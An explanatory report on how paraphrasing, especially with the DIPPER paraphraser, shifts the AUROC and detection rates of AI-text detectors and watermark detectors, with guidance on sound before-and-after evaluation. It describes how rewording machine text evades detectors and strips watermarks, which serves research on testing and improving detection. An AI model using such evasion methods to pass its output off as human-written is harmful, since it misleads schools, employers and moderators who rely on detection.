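# Why paraphrasing changes AUROC differently across AI-text detectors

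## AI-text detectors, paraphrasing and AUROC

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model or a person wrote a given text. Schools use detectors to check essays, websites to moderate posts, and employers to screen applications. Before machine-written text reaches a detector, someone has often corrected it, shortened it or run it through another program that reworded it. Paraphrasing is rewording that keeps the meaning, and since 2023 researchers have used it as a standard test of how well detectors work on altered text. The first results suggested that paraphrasing makes machine text harder to detect. In later results, the same paraphraser, applied to the same texts, makes some detectors worse at telling machine text from human text, barely affects others and makes others better.

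### What a detector computes

A detector gives each text a number, called the detector score. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) writes the detector as a function D that maps every possible text to a real number. A user then picks a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as machine-written. The user can make the threshold stricter or more lenient without changing the detector.

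Detectors report raw scores on different scales. One returns a probability between 0 and 1, another a ratio, and some give machine text lower scores. From here on, a higher score means more machine-like text, the convention Shill and Nandi (2026) used in *Attacking Only Half the Data* to align the nine detectors they compared. If a reversed score isn't flipped, a good detector will appear to do worse than guessing.

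AI-text detectors differ in how they score a text. A token-probability detector runs a language model over the text and measures how predictable each token (a word or piece of a word) is to that model. Machine text tends to consist of likely tokens, so predictable text gets a high score. This kind of detector needs no training on labelled examples, so many papers call it "zero-shot". The most commonly discussed are DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

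A trained classifier is a neural network, often a version of the language model RoBERTa, that developers have fitted to a large set of texts labelled as human-written or machine-generated. It learns which features to use from these examples, so it can do well on similar text and badly on text from a newer model or a different domain.

A watermark detector looks for a mark that the generator, the language model that wrote the text, deliberately added. In the best-known scheme, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, and the generator favours green tokens. The detector applies the same rule and counts the green tokens, so it works only on text from a generator that adds the watermark.

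A style-based detector compares how texts are written. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Reddit comments by five million people to give similar vectors (lists of numbers) to samples by the same author. They then scored new text by how close its vector was to the vector of a few samples known to come from a particular language model.

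Papers use different names for the types of detector. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million texts, calls token-probability detectors "metric-based" and trained classifiers "neural". It groups commercial products such as GPTZero separately because the companies give no direct access to their models.

### Surface features and abstract features

Whether a detector copes with paraphrasing ought to depend on what it measures, and a made-up example shows the distinction that matters. Take this sentence:

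> Although the bridge reopened in May, most drivers still take the longer route; they don't trust the repairs.

A paraphraser might return this:

> The bridge reopened in May, but most drivers still take the long way round because they don't trust the repair.

Surface features are properties of the exact wording and formatting, such as tokens, punctuation marks and line breaks. Most of them have changed in this paraphrase. "Drivers" has become "motorists", and the semicolon and the contraction are gone. Abstract features can survive a change of wording. Here the meaning is the same, the ideas come in the same order (the reopening, the habit, the reason), and both versions contrast a fact with a behaviour and then explain the behaviour.

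This report groups writing style with the abstract features only because style can survive paraphrasing, though some of it is usually lost. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) defines style as the features that a paraphrase changes, including punctuation, syntax and word choice. Under that definition, much of what this report calls surface features would be style, so the claim that "style survives paraphrasing" can be true in one paper and false by definition in another.

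Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, draw a similar distinction to explain why paraphrasing ruins watermarks but hardly affects the detectability of text from language models they trained to be easy to detect. They suggest that watermarks are in surface-level token patterns, while their trained models may have learned sentence structures and stylistic habits that rewording cannot easily remove. They label this an interpretation and did not test it. Researchers in this field commonly make such inferences about which features a detector relies on from how its scores change.

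### How researchers paraphrase

Most of the studies use the same paraphraser, DIPPER. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built it by fine-tuning T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of paraphrases, taken from novels with more than one English translation. For each pair, they shuffled the sentences of one version, calculated how much the two versions differed in vocabulary and in word order, and put those two figures at the front of the input. They then trained DIPPER to produce the other version. Users can therefore control how much DIPPER changes the vocabulary and the word order by setting each figure from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. A lexical setting of 20 changes roughly a fifth of the words.

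"Paraphrased with DIPPER" therefore covers quite different treatments. Saito and colleagues set both the word and order controls to 60, while Rivera Soto and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, used 20 for words and 0 for order, a much lighter edit. DIPPER also doesn't always preserve meaning. Krishna and colleagues found that between 88% and 99% of the paraphrases were as close to the original as human paraphrases typically are, by an automatic measure of similarity. But when Saito and colleagues had a language model grade essays on a nine-point scale, the score for Llama-3's essays fell from 6.77 to 5.46 after DIPPER. They attributed the drop to DIPPER being an older model that writes less well than Llama-3.

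The other common way to paraphrase is to ask a chat model. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman et al., 2023) gave ChatGPT the instruction "paraphrase the following text. keep similar length" and left nearly every other setting at its default. This method has no parameter that controls how much of the text changes. Detectors are also built to catch text from chat models, so the same model may be the paraphraser in one experiment and the generator in another.

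Some paraphrasers are tuned against a particular detector, and their rewrites can defeat detectors that withstand ordinary paraphrasing, which takes no account of any detector. DIPPER is an ordinary paraphraser in this sense, because it was built to stress-test detectors but trained without one.

### AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR

To say that a detector got better or worse, researchers need a measure that does not hang on one user's threshold. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, as the threshold slides from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning, which needs no curve. Take every possible pair of one machine text and one human text and count the pairs in which the machine text has the higher score:

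AUROC = (pairs with the machine text scoring higher) / (machine texts × human texts)

AUROC is the share of human-machine text pairs in which the machine text scores higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. Suppose three human texts score 1, 2 and 4, and three machine texts score 3, 5 and 6, which makes nine pairs. The machine text at 3 outscores the human texts at 1 and 2 but not the one at 4, so it contributes two pairs. The machine texts at 5 and 6 each outscore all three human texts and contribute six more. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

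AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. At 0.5 the detector does no better than chance, at 1 it scores every machine text above every human text, and below 0.5 it tends to score human texts higher. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100, so 0.89 appears as 89.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the top machine text's score rose from 6 to 600, AUROC would stay at 0.89. If the machine text scoring 5 dropped to 3.5, it would rank below the human text scoring 4, and AUROC would fall to 7/9, or 0.78. A paraphraser can therefore change every score a detector gives without changing AUROC.

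AUROC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates too high for a school to accept. A detector that wrongly flags one student in five is useless even if its AUROC is high. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of machine texts caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of unaltered human texts. To calculate it, researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the human texts' scores and find the share of machine texts that score above it. Krishna and colleagues add that even 1% is probably too high in practice.

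The six scores above are too few to set a 1% threshold, but they illustrate how one works. The most lenient threshold that flags no human text lies just above 4, and it catches two of the three machine texts. With a hundred human texts, a single text would determine the 1% threshold, so the measure is unstable in small samples. Shill and Nandi reduced the risk of a threshold fitting its sample by chance by setting each threshold on half of their human texts and measuring on the other half. On the RAID texts, those thresholds flagged 1.1% of the human texts in the other half, close to the intended 1%.

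Two variants cause confusion when people compare papers. Dugan and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 5%, while Rivera Soto and colleagues report AUROC(1), the area covering only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of human texts. A score of 69 is respectable for AUROC(1) but weak for ordinary AUROC.

### What the 2023 tests found, and what came after

Two concurrent studies led people to expect that paraphrasing defeats detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, write 1,000 news passages of about 300 tokens each, then rewrote them one sentence at a time with a light, 222-million-parameter paraphraser. The AUROC of DetectGPT, a token-probability detector, fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance. A trained classifier from OpenAI held up much better, with its TPR at 1% FPR falling from 100% to about 92%.

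One detector in that study improved after paraphrasing, though it did badly both before and after. It scores a text by entropy, which is how uncertain a language model is about each next token. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that language models have memorised some of the human articles, and that paraphrasing might raise the entropy of those articles. But by their description they paraphrased only the machine texts, so the human scores could not have changed and the gain remains unexplained.

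Krishna and colleagues used DIPPER on text from three generators and measured TPR at 1% FPR, so their figures do not line up with the AUROC figures above. These are their results for passages in which GPT2-XL, a larger version of the same model, continued Wikipedia articles, with both of DIPPER's dials at 60:

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR, original | TPR at 1% FPR, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark detector | 100.0% | 57.2% |
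| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 28.5% |

Detection fell for every detector except RankGen, which flagged the paraphrases about twice as often as the originals. The same thing happened with the other two generators. RankGen's developers trained it to recognise good continuations of a prompt, and Krishna and colleagues used it as a detector. They think it flagged more of the paraphrases because those were worse continuations than the originals. Among the smaller exceptions, OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions before paraphrasing, 43.1% after a light or moderate paraphrase, and 38.1% at the strongest setting. Three of the five detectors in the table caught so little before paraphrasing that their detection rates could not fall much.

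For some years, discussion focused on the collapse of DetectGPT and gave little attention to RankGen. Later tests routinely found changes in both directions. In RAID, where DIPPER is one of eleven ways of altering a text, the change in detection accuracy ranged from −15.4 to +16.2 points across detectors. Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on texts drawn from RAID and found that AUROC rose for five after DIPPER and fell for four. Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while a plain measure of average token probability fell from 0.752 to 0.693. In the same experiment, TPR at 1% FPR fell for all nine, so Binoculars improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

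Paraphrasing can also raise a single detector's AUROC on some kinds of text and lower it on others. Saito and colleagues tested a trained classifier called MAGE on text by Llama-3, using the same DIPPER settings throughout. Its AUROC dropped from 97.2 to 86.9 on news summaries but rose from 89.4 to 94.0 on essays. Sorting detectors into robust and fragile ones is therefore not enough.

There are four candidate explanations for a change in AUROC after paraphrasing, and more than one can hold at once:

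- Paraphrasing destroys the signal that the detector measures, or the signal survives, and AUROC falls or holds accordingly.
- The paraphraser adds a signature of its own, detectable traces that the detector picks up whatever has become of the generator's.
- The rewritten text comes to resemble the machine examples in the detector's training data more than the original did, or to resemble the human examples.
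- The evaluation design produces the change, for instance because the researchers paraphrase the machine texts and compare them with human texts that nobody has paraphrased.

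## Set up the before-and-after comparison

Of those four explanations, it makes sense to check the evaluation design first, because a badly built comparison can change AUROC on its own. In the basic procedure, a researcher scores human and machine texts with a detector, paraphrases the machine texts, scores the paraphrases with the same detector and compares the two AUROCs. Nearly every step involves a choice that can produce a false rise or fall in AUROC.

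Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two closely related language models, will serve as the example. Shill and Nandi (October 2026) ran it and eight other detectors on samples from two datasets. They took 720 machine texts by eleven generators and 1,440 human texts from RAID, spread evenly over eight kinds of writing, together with eleven altered versions of each text, one of them a DIPPER paraphrase. They drew equally large samples with seven alterations from a second benchmark, *DetectRL* (2024). DIPPER lowered every detector's TPR at 1% FPR on RAID, even where AUROC rose. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while TPR at 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%.

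### The paraphraser and its settings

DIPPER's settings differ from study to study, so a report has to state them. Dugan and colleagues built RAID's paraphrases with DIPPER set to 60 for word changes and 0 for reordering, three sentences at a time. *DivScore* (2025), a paper on detecting machine text in specialised fields such as medicine and law, used 20 for both, which it called a moderate strength.

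The original DIPPER experiments show how much the paraphrasing settings matter. DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT2-XL text fell from 70.3% to 4.6% at the strongest setting that Krishna and colleagues tried. With no reordering, the rate was 28.7% at a lexical setting of 20, 15.4% at 40 and 8.7% at 60. RankGen's rate rose at each of these steps. Two papers could both accurately report DetectGPT's detection rate after DIPPER and differ by a factor of six.

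AUROC can rise or fall depending on the paraphraser. DetectRL has three kinds of paraphrase: DIPPER, translation into Chinese and back with Google Translate, and polishing by a language model. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.96 on the original DetectRL texts, 0.97 after DIPPER, 0.60 after back-translation and 0.86 after polishing. Its detection rate was 73% on the original texts, 78% after DIPPER, 9% after back-translation and 60% after polishing. Averaging the three paraphrase results would show a large fall and hide the slight improvement after DIPPER.

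### Pair each text with its own paraphrase

Every paraphrase should be traceable to its original, and the comparison should include both. If the originals and paraphrases come from different samples, the AUROC change also reflects any difference in topic, generator or length between the samples.

Paraphrasers also fail sometimes. Shill and Nandi had to drop a paraphrase that was only an ellipsis. Failed outputs are unlikely to be a random selection, so a researcher who removes one should also remove its original. Keeping every output is also reasonable if the write-up gives the failure rate. Perrone and Romano (2026) kept every output in *ARB*, a benchmark that matches each human text with machine-written and machine-rewritten versions, and reported that 0.67% of the generated texts were very short, refusals, duplicates or not in English.

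Matching texts to their sources can also expose wrong labels. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 "human" records in one of DetectRL's ready-made evaluation sets contained machine text, so they sampled the raw corpus instead. If a third of the supposed human texts were ordinary machine texts, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.83, because it would have to guess on the third of pairs where both texts were machine-written.

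### Keep the mix of generators fixed

A detector's AUROC can vary greatly with the model that generated the text. Shill and Nandi scored unaltered RAID text from eleven generators under two decoding methods. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token, while in sampling it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on greedy ChatGPT text and 0.430, worse than chance, on sampled text from MPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. This gap of 0.570 is about three times Binoculars' largest loss from any of the eleven alterations. For eight of the nine detectors, the generator affected AUROC more than the worst alteration did.

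The effect on a pooled AUROC is easy to calculate. When the human texts stay the same, the AUROC over several generators is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by each generator's share of the machine texts:

AUROC(pooled) = share₁ × AUROC₁ + share₂ × AUROC₂ + …

Binoculars would score 0.715 if half the machine texts came from greedy ChatGPT and half from sampled MPT, but about 0.86 if three quarters came from ChatGPT. That gain of 0.14, without any paraphrasing, is larger than the 0.081 gain that followed DIPPER. A dataset's own proportions are not a safe default either. RAID has 59,884 unaltered texts from each open model and 29,942 from each closed one, because only the open models offered a repetition penalty, which doubled their number of generation settings. A random sample from RAID therefore leans heavily towards open models, including those whose text is hardest to detect.

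Separate results also show where a change comes from. Binoculars already ranked every greedy ChatGPT text above every human text, so paraphrasing could not improve that result. The rise in pooled AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 must come from generators on which Binoculars did less well. The pooled figure alone doesn't show whether paraphrasing helps detection generally or only on a few old base models.

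### Compare texts of the same length

Short texts give a detector less evidence, and some detectors score them differently whether a human or a machine wrote them. In RAID, the human texts average 378.5 tokens and GPT-3's average 185.6, so length may partly separate the classes. Paraphrasing also changes length. Perrone and Romano asked four language models to rewrite texts at about the same length, but the human texts shrank to 80% of their original word count and the machine texts to 89%.

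To measure the effect of text length, Shill and Nandi took a fifth of their source texts and cut both the human and machine texts to 50, 100 and 200 words. Binoculars' performance stayed stable. Fast-DetectGPT, another token-probability detector, detected 72% of full-length machine texts but only 32% at 50 words, while still flagging only 1% of human texts. RADAR, a trained classifier, appeared to improve, with its detection rate rising from 24% on full texts to 74% at 50 words, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human texts. If only the machine texts had been shortened, RADAR would have looked excellent at detecting short machine text. A paraphraser that shortens its input has the same effect when only the machine texts are paraphrased.

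Krishna and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting the original, its paraphrase and the matching human text to the length of the shortest of the three. Their result therefore applies to truncated texts. If there are enough texts, it is better to report results for natural and matched lengths separately.

### Fix the threshold on other human texts

The threshold used to calculate detection rates must stay the same when the texts change. For Binoculars on RAID, Shill and Nandi used half of their human texts to set a threshold of −0.869 (Binoculars' scores can be negative once reversed so that higher means more machine-like). This threshold flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human texts (0.8%) and 531 of the 720 machine texts (74%). They then applied the same threshold to every altered text.

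Studies often set the threshold on the same texts they evaluate, which guarantees the target false positive rate only on those texts. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) did this with 92 human passages and a 5% rate in *Humanized but Still True?*, which tests tools that rewrite machine text to look human. They disclosed this, called it an "oracle operating point" that does not describe real use, and based their main conclusions on AUROC. With 92 passages, four or five texts determine the threshold.

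Refitting the threshold for each condition is a bigger problem. According to Shill and Nandi, DetectRL's evaluation picks a new threshold for every alteration to maximize the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. If paraphrasing raises all the scores, the threshold rises with them, and the results leave out the people whom the old threshold would now wrongly accuse. For this reason, *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for testing detectors, uses the same threshold for unaltered and altered text.

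Detectors with adjustable settings need a further split of the data. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tuned detectors on one set of RAID texts, set thresholds on another and tested on a third. They kept each human text in the same set as all its machine-written counterparts, so no test text was closely related to a text used for tuning.

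### Put an interval on the change

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the test texts, with replacement, and recompute the result. They repeat this a thousand times or more and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The threshold is also an estimate, so Shill and Nandi refitted it in each of their 1,000 rounds.

Binoculars' detection rate fell by six points on RAID (95% interval for the change: −12.9 to −0.8 points). With 720 machine texts, the fall is barely statistically significant. With 100, the interval would probably have been two to three times as wide and would have included zero. Many of the exceptions and reversals in this literature are no larger than six points.

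Each round of the bootstrap should draw a source text together with all its versions, as Perrone and Romano did. The original and the paraphrase share a topic and a generator, so drawing them separately discards the pairing and usually widens the confidence interval. Passages from the same article should also be drawn together. Wang and colleagues had 92 passages from 68 articles and at first drew passages independently, then switched to drawing whole articles. The switch moved no endpoint of any interval on the full set by more than 0.012, but it could have a far larger effect on a dataset with dozens of excerpts per book.

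### Paraphrase the human text too, or leave it alone

So far only the machine texts have gone through the paraphraser. This is normal practice because, as Li, Zhou and colleagues explain, leaving the human texts alone keeps the reference fixed, so any change in the result comes from the altered machine texts. This evaluation is one-sided. A two-sided evaluation also paraphrases the human texts in the same way and compares the two sets of paraphrases.

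Let S be the detector's score, H and M the unaltered human and machine texts, and H′ and M′ their paraphrases. Write AUROC(A, B) for the probability that a random score from B is higher than a random score from A. Then:

Original AUROC = AUROC(S(H), S(M))

One-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(H), S(M′))

Two-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(H′), S(M′))

The six scores from the earlier example show how much one-sided and two-sided AUROC can differ. The human texts scored 1, 2 and 4 and the machine texts 3, 5 and 6, for an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose paraphrasing moves the machine texts to 5, 5.5 and 6. They all now outscore every unaltered human text, so the one-sided AUROC is 1. But suppose the same paraphraser moves the human texts to 3, 5.2 and 5.8. The machine text now has the higher score in only six of the nine pairs, and the two-sided AUROC is 0.67. It falls because paraphrasing made the human texts look more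 machine-like by a larger amount, on average, than it did the machine texts.

Binoculars follows this pattern on both datasets:

| Binoculars | RAID, original | RAID, after DIPPER | DetectRL, original | DetectRL, after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided AUROC | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Two-sided AUROC | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Machine texts flagged | 74% | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| Human texts flagged | 1% | 14% | 1% | 8% |

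On RAID, a threshold that wrongly flags one in a hundred human-written texts flags one in seven after DIPPER paraphrases them. If a school received equal numbers of human and machine essays, all paraphrased, about one in six flagged essays would be human-written.

On RAID, the two-sided AUROC after DIPPER was below the original for all nine detectors, significantly so for eight. Across both datasets, Shill and Nandi tested 162 pairs of a detector and an alteration. The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 pairs, significantly in 31. The two-sided AUROC rose significantly in none and fell significantly in 93. Most of these alterations were not paraphrases. Of the 31 significant one-sided gains, 12 came from DIPPER and 16 from edits that insert invisible characters or swap letters for lookalikes. The most striking case among the paraphrases is RADAR on back-translated DetectRL text. Its one-sided AUROC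 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.55, and it flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts.

Perrone and Romano found a similar figure for Binoculars using different texts and chat models instead of DIPPER. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars flagged 93.5% of direct machine text, 83.0% of machine text rewritten by the same model, and 15.1% of human text rewritten by a model. They count rewritten human text as machine text, so they treat 15.1% as a low detection rate. A two-sided evaluation counts it as human text, which makes 15.1% a false positive rate fifteen times the target. The disagreement is over whether a person who has a model rework their own draft has written the result.

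### Which design answers which question

A one-sided evaluation is appropriate when only machine text is paraphrased in practice, for instance when some students have a chatbot write and reword their essays while the rest hand in their own writing without paraphrasing it. The one-sided AUROC then compares the same kinds of text that the detector will face. Even if the detector succeeds by recognising the paraphraser, it still flags the right essays, so the gain for Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935 is real in that setting.

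The two-sided evaluation, which paraphrases both human and AI text, is appropriate if people also paraphrase their own writing. Grammar tools and rewriting assistants make this common, especially among people writing in a second language. The two-sided evaluation is also better for finding why AUROC changes, because a detector that only recognised DIPPER's paraphrasing would score close to 1 in the one-sided evaluation and 0.5 in the two-sided one.

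Most real settings lie in between, and the figures can be mixed. If a share q of human writers use the same paraphraser and all the machine text has been through it:

AUROC = (1 − q) × one-sided AUROC + q × two-sided AUROC

For Binoculars on RAID, AUROC stays above the original 0.854 until about two thirds of the human writers paraphrase. The false positive rate rises much sooner, from 1% to about 2.3% if one human text in ten has been through DIPPER. So a small amount of paraphrasing by honest writers hardly changes AUROC but more than doubles the number of people wrongly flagged.

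These numbers come only from English texts, and Shill and Nandi's datasets date from 2024, so the results may differ for newer generators. The fall in detection rates also depends on the dataset. On DetectRL, DIPPER raised the detection rate of five of the nine detectors, including Binoculars, whereas the two-sided losses appeared on both datasets.

Newer paraphrasers may make human text look more human to a detector, whereas DIPPER made it look more machine-written. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, rewrite 38 passages of US government prose in a stiff, formal style. Binoculars separated the human originals from the rewrites with an AUROC of 0.37, which means it usually scored the rewrites as more human than the originals. The sample is small and covers one kind of writing, and the prompt asked for an exaggerated style. But if the result holds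 more widely, paraphrasing human text with a current model would lower the false positive rate, and Binoculars' 14% would apply to DIPPER rather than to paraphrasing in general.

### What to report

- The paraphraser and its version, the settings or the full prompt, the number of passes, and a measure of how much of the meaning survived.
- The number of failed paraphrases, and whether their originals stayed in the comparison.
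- AUROC for each generator and decoding method, with each one's share of the pooled figure.
- Text lengths before and after paraphrasing for both classes, and results at matched lengths.
- The threshold, the human texts behind it, and the false positive rate it gives on other unaltered human texts.
- AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR side by side, each with an interval for the change, resampled by source text or by article.
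- One-sided and two-sided AUROC, and the share of paraphrased human texts flagged at the unchanged threshold.
- The language, the kinds of writing and the year of the texts.

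## Work out from the scores why AUROC moved

AUROC depends only on how the human and machine scores are ordered, so it changes only when a human text and a machine text switch order. Researchers can compare each text's score before and after paraphrasing to see which class's scores shifted, in which direction, and whether they all shifted by a similar amount.

### Two bell curves

Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and machine scores follow another. AUROC then depends on just four numbers, the mean and variance of each curve:

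AUROC = Φ((mean M − mean H) / √(var M + var H))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, that lies below z. AUROC is the probability that a random machine score minus a random human score is above zero. This difference also follows a bell curve, and the formula comes from its mean, which is the gap between the two means, and its variance, which is the sum of the two variances.

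Paraphrasing can therefore raise AUROC by widening the gap between the mean human and machine scores or by narrowing the spread of scores. If human scores follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and machine scores follow N(2, 4), AUROC is 0.81. If paraphrasing narrows the machine scores to N(2, 1), AUROC rises to 0.92 even though their mean doesn't change. TPR at 1% FPR falls from 44% to 37%, because the threshold is 2.33, just above the machine mean, and the narrowing moves some machine texts below the threshold. AUROC and the detection rate can thus move in opposite directions, as they did for Binoculars after DIPPER, even if the average score doesn't change.

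Real scores do not follow the model exactly. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024), a review of medical tests, calls the model theoretical and warns against relying on it in small samples. The formula helps explain a change in AUROC, but the AUROC itself should come from counting pairs.

### Measure how far each class moved

Shill and Nandi measure movement with a normalised score shift. For every text in a class they subtract the original's score from the altered version's, average the differences, and divide by the gap between the class means on unaltered text:

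shift(class) = mean of [S(altered) − S(original)] / (mean S(M) − mean S(H))

A shift of +1 means the class moved towards the machine end by the full original gap. Dividing by the gap makes shifts comparable across detectors with different score scales. As a fraction of the original gap, the one-sided gap after paraphrasing is 1 + shift(M), and the two-sided gap is 1 + shift(M) − shift(H).

Shill and Nandi's test of synonym substitution, which replaced about a fifth of the words in each RAID text, shows how to read these figures:

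| Detector | Shift, machine | Shift, human | AUROC, original | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | −0.74 | −0.30 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | −1.01 | −0.68 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| RADAR | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

For Binoculars, 26% of the gap remains in the one-sided comparison and 56% in the two-sided one. The two-sided AUROC is higher because synonym replacement also made human texts look more human. With DIPPER, the two-sided AUROC was lower. Fast-DetectGPT's scores for machine texts fell by the entire gap, so on average they matched those of unaltered human texts. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, equal means would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever the spreads. The measured AUROC was 0.58, so the two sets cannot both follow bell curves.

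Unlike AUROC, the normalised shift depends on the scale of the scores. This matters because many trained classifiers output probabilities that crowd near 0 and 1. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes one that gave 60.4% of 5,000 human texts a machine probability of at least 0.95, on kinds of writing absent from its training data. Its AUROC was still that of a strong detector, since a human text at 0.95 ranks below a machine text at 0.999. Those two scores differ by 0.049, as do 0.500 and 0.549, but the first pair is much further apart in odds. Converting each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), makes the differences 3.96 and 0.20. The conversion gives more sensible shifts for this kind of detector, and it keeps the texts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

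### A constructed example: AUROC rises, detection falls

An average shift can hide two groups of texts moving in opposite directions. The following numbers are invented to show how.

Human scores follow N(0, 1). Three quarters of the machine texts come from generators that the detector finds easy, and their scores follow N(5, 1). The other quarter come from generators that it misreads, and their scores follow N(−0.5, 1), slightly below human text. (Binoculars really does have such a split, between ChatGPT and MPT.) AUROC over the mixture is the weighted average:

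AUROC = 0.75 × Φ(5/√2) + 0.25 × Φ(−0.5/√2) = 0.75 × 0.9998 + 0.25 × 0.362 = 0.84

A paraphraser now rewrites every machine text, easy or hard, into much the same prose, and all the scores move to N(2.8, 1).

| Machine texts | Scores | AUROC against unaltered human text | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy generators, original | N(5, 1) | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| Hard generators, original | N(−0.5, 1) | 0.36 | 0.2% |
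| All, original | mixture, mean 3.6 | 0.84 | 75% |
| All, paraphrased | N(2.8, 1) | 0.98 | 68% |

The easy texts lose 2.2 points each but still outscore nearly every human text, so their AUROC falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. The hard texts gain 3.3 points, and their AUROC rises from 0.36 to 0.98. Almost a third of the easy texts fall below the strict threshold, and the newly caught hard texts do not make up for that loss.

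AUROC rose by 0.14 here even though the average machine text became less machine-like, with a normalised shift of −0.23, which on its own would suggest a fall. Applying the bell-curve formula to the whole mixture also gives the wrong original AUROC, 0.90 instead of 0.84.

Whether paraphrasing helps or hurts detection also depends on the false positive rate. The ROC curves from before and after paraphrasing cross at a rate of about 1.7%. Paraphrasing hurts detection below that rate and helps above it. At 5%, the rate that RAID uses, paraphrasing raises the share of machine texts caught from 75% to 88%. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki advise against comparing tests by AUROC when their ROC curves cross.

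If the same paraphraser moves human texts to N(1.5, 1), the two-sided AUROC is Φ(1.3/√2) = 0.82, a little below the original 0.84, and the unchanged threshold flags 20% of the paraphrased human texts. Of the paraphrased machine texts' mean score of 2.8, roughly 1.5 points come from a shift that the paraphraser also gives human texts, and the remaining 1.3 points still separate the two sources.

Plotting each text's change in score against its original score reveals such a pattern in real data. A paraphraser that pulls all scores towards one value produces a downward slope, with high scores falling and low scores rising. Colouring the points by generator shows whether the low-scoring texts come from the same generator.

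### A limit on every detector

These methods describe what one detector did with the texts, but Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on what any detector could do. The limit depends on total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart the probability distributions of human and machine texts are. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes TV as one minus the overlap of the two distributions, and notes that with equal numbers of human and machine texts the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2.

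The limit follows in two steps. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set, so TPR can exceed FPR by at most TV. The whole ROC curve therefore lies on or below the line TPR = FPR + TV, cut off at 1. The area under that line gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC can be at most 0.68 when the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and at most 0.875 when it is 0.5. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human texts, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

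Even the best detector usually falls short of this cap. It scores each text by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is from the machine than from a person. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, write that this detector attains the limit for any pair of distributions. That is true of the gap between TPR and FPR, which reaches TV at one threshold, but AUROC could reach its cap only if the ROC curve followed the limiting line along its whole length. If each text were just a score, drawn from N(0, 1) for humans and N(2.8, 1) for machines, TV would be 0.84 and the cap 0.987, but the best achievable AUROC would be 0.976. Sadasivan and colleagues show only that, for a given human distribution, someone could construct a machine distribution that reaches the cap.

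Nobody can calculate TV for real prose, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues made a rough estimate by sorting tokens into five groups and comparing sequences of groups, and found that larger GPT-2 models came closer to human web text. Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing to measure against, since a lawyer and a schoolchild write differently. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a TV of 0.1 caps AUROC at about 0.6 for one sample, but that TV grows towards 1 with more independent samples from the same source. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are not independent and that a teacher cannot ask for many essays.

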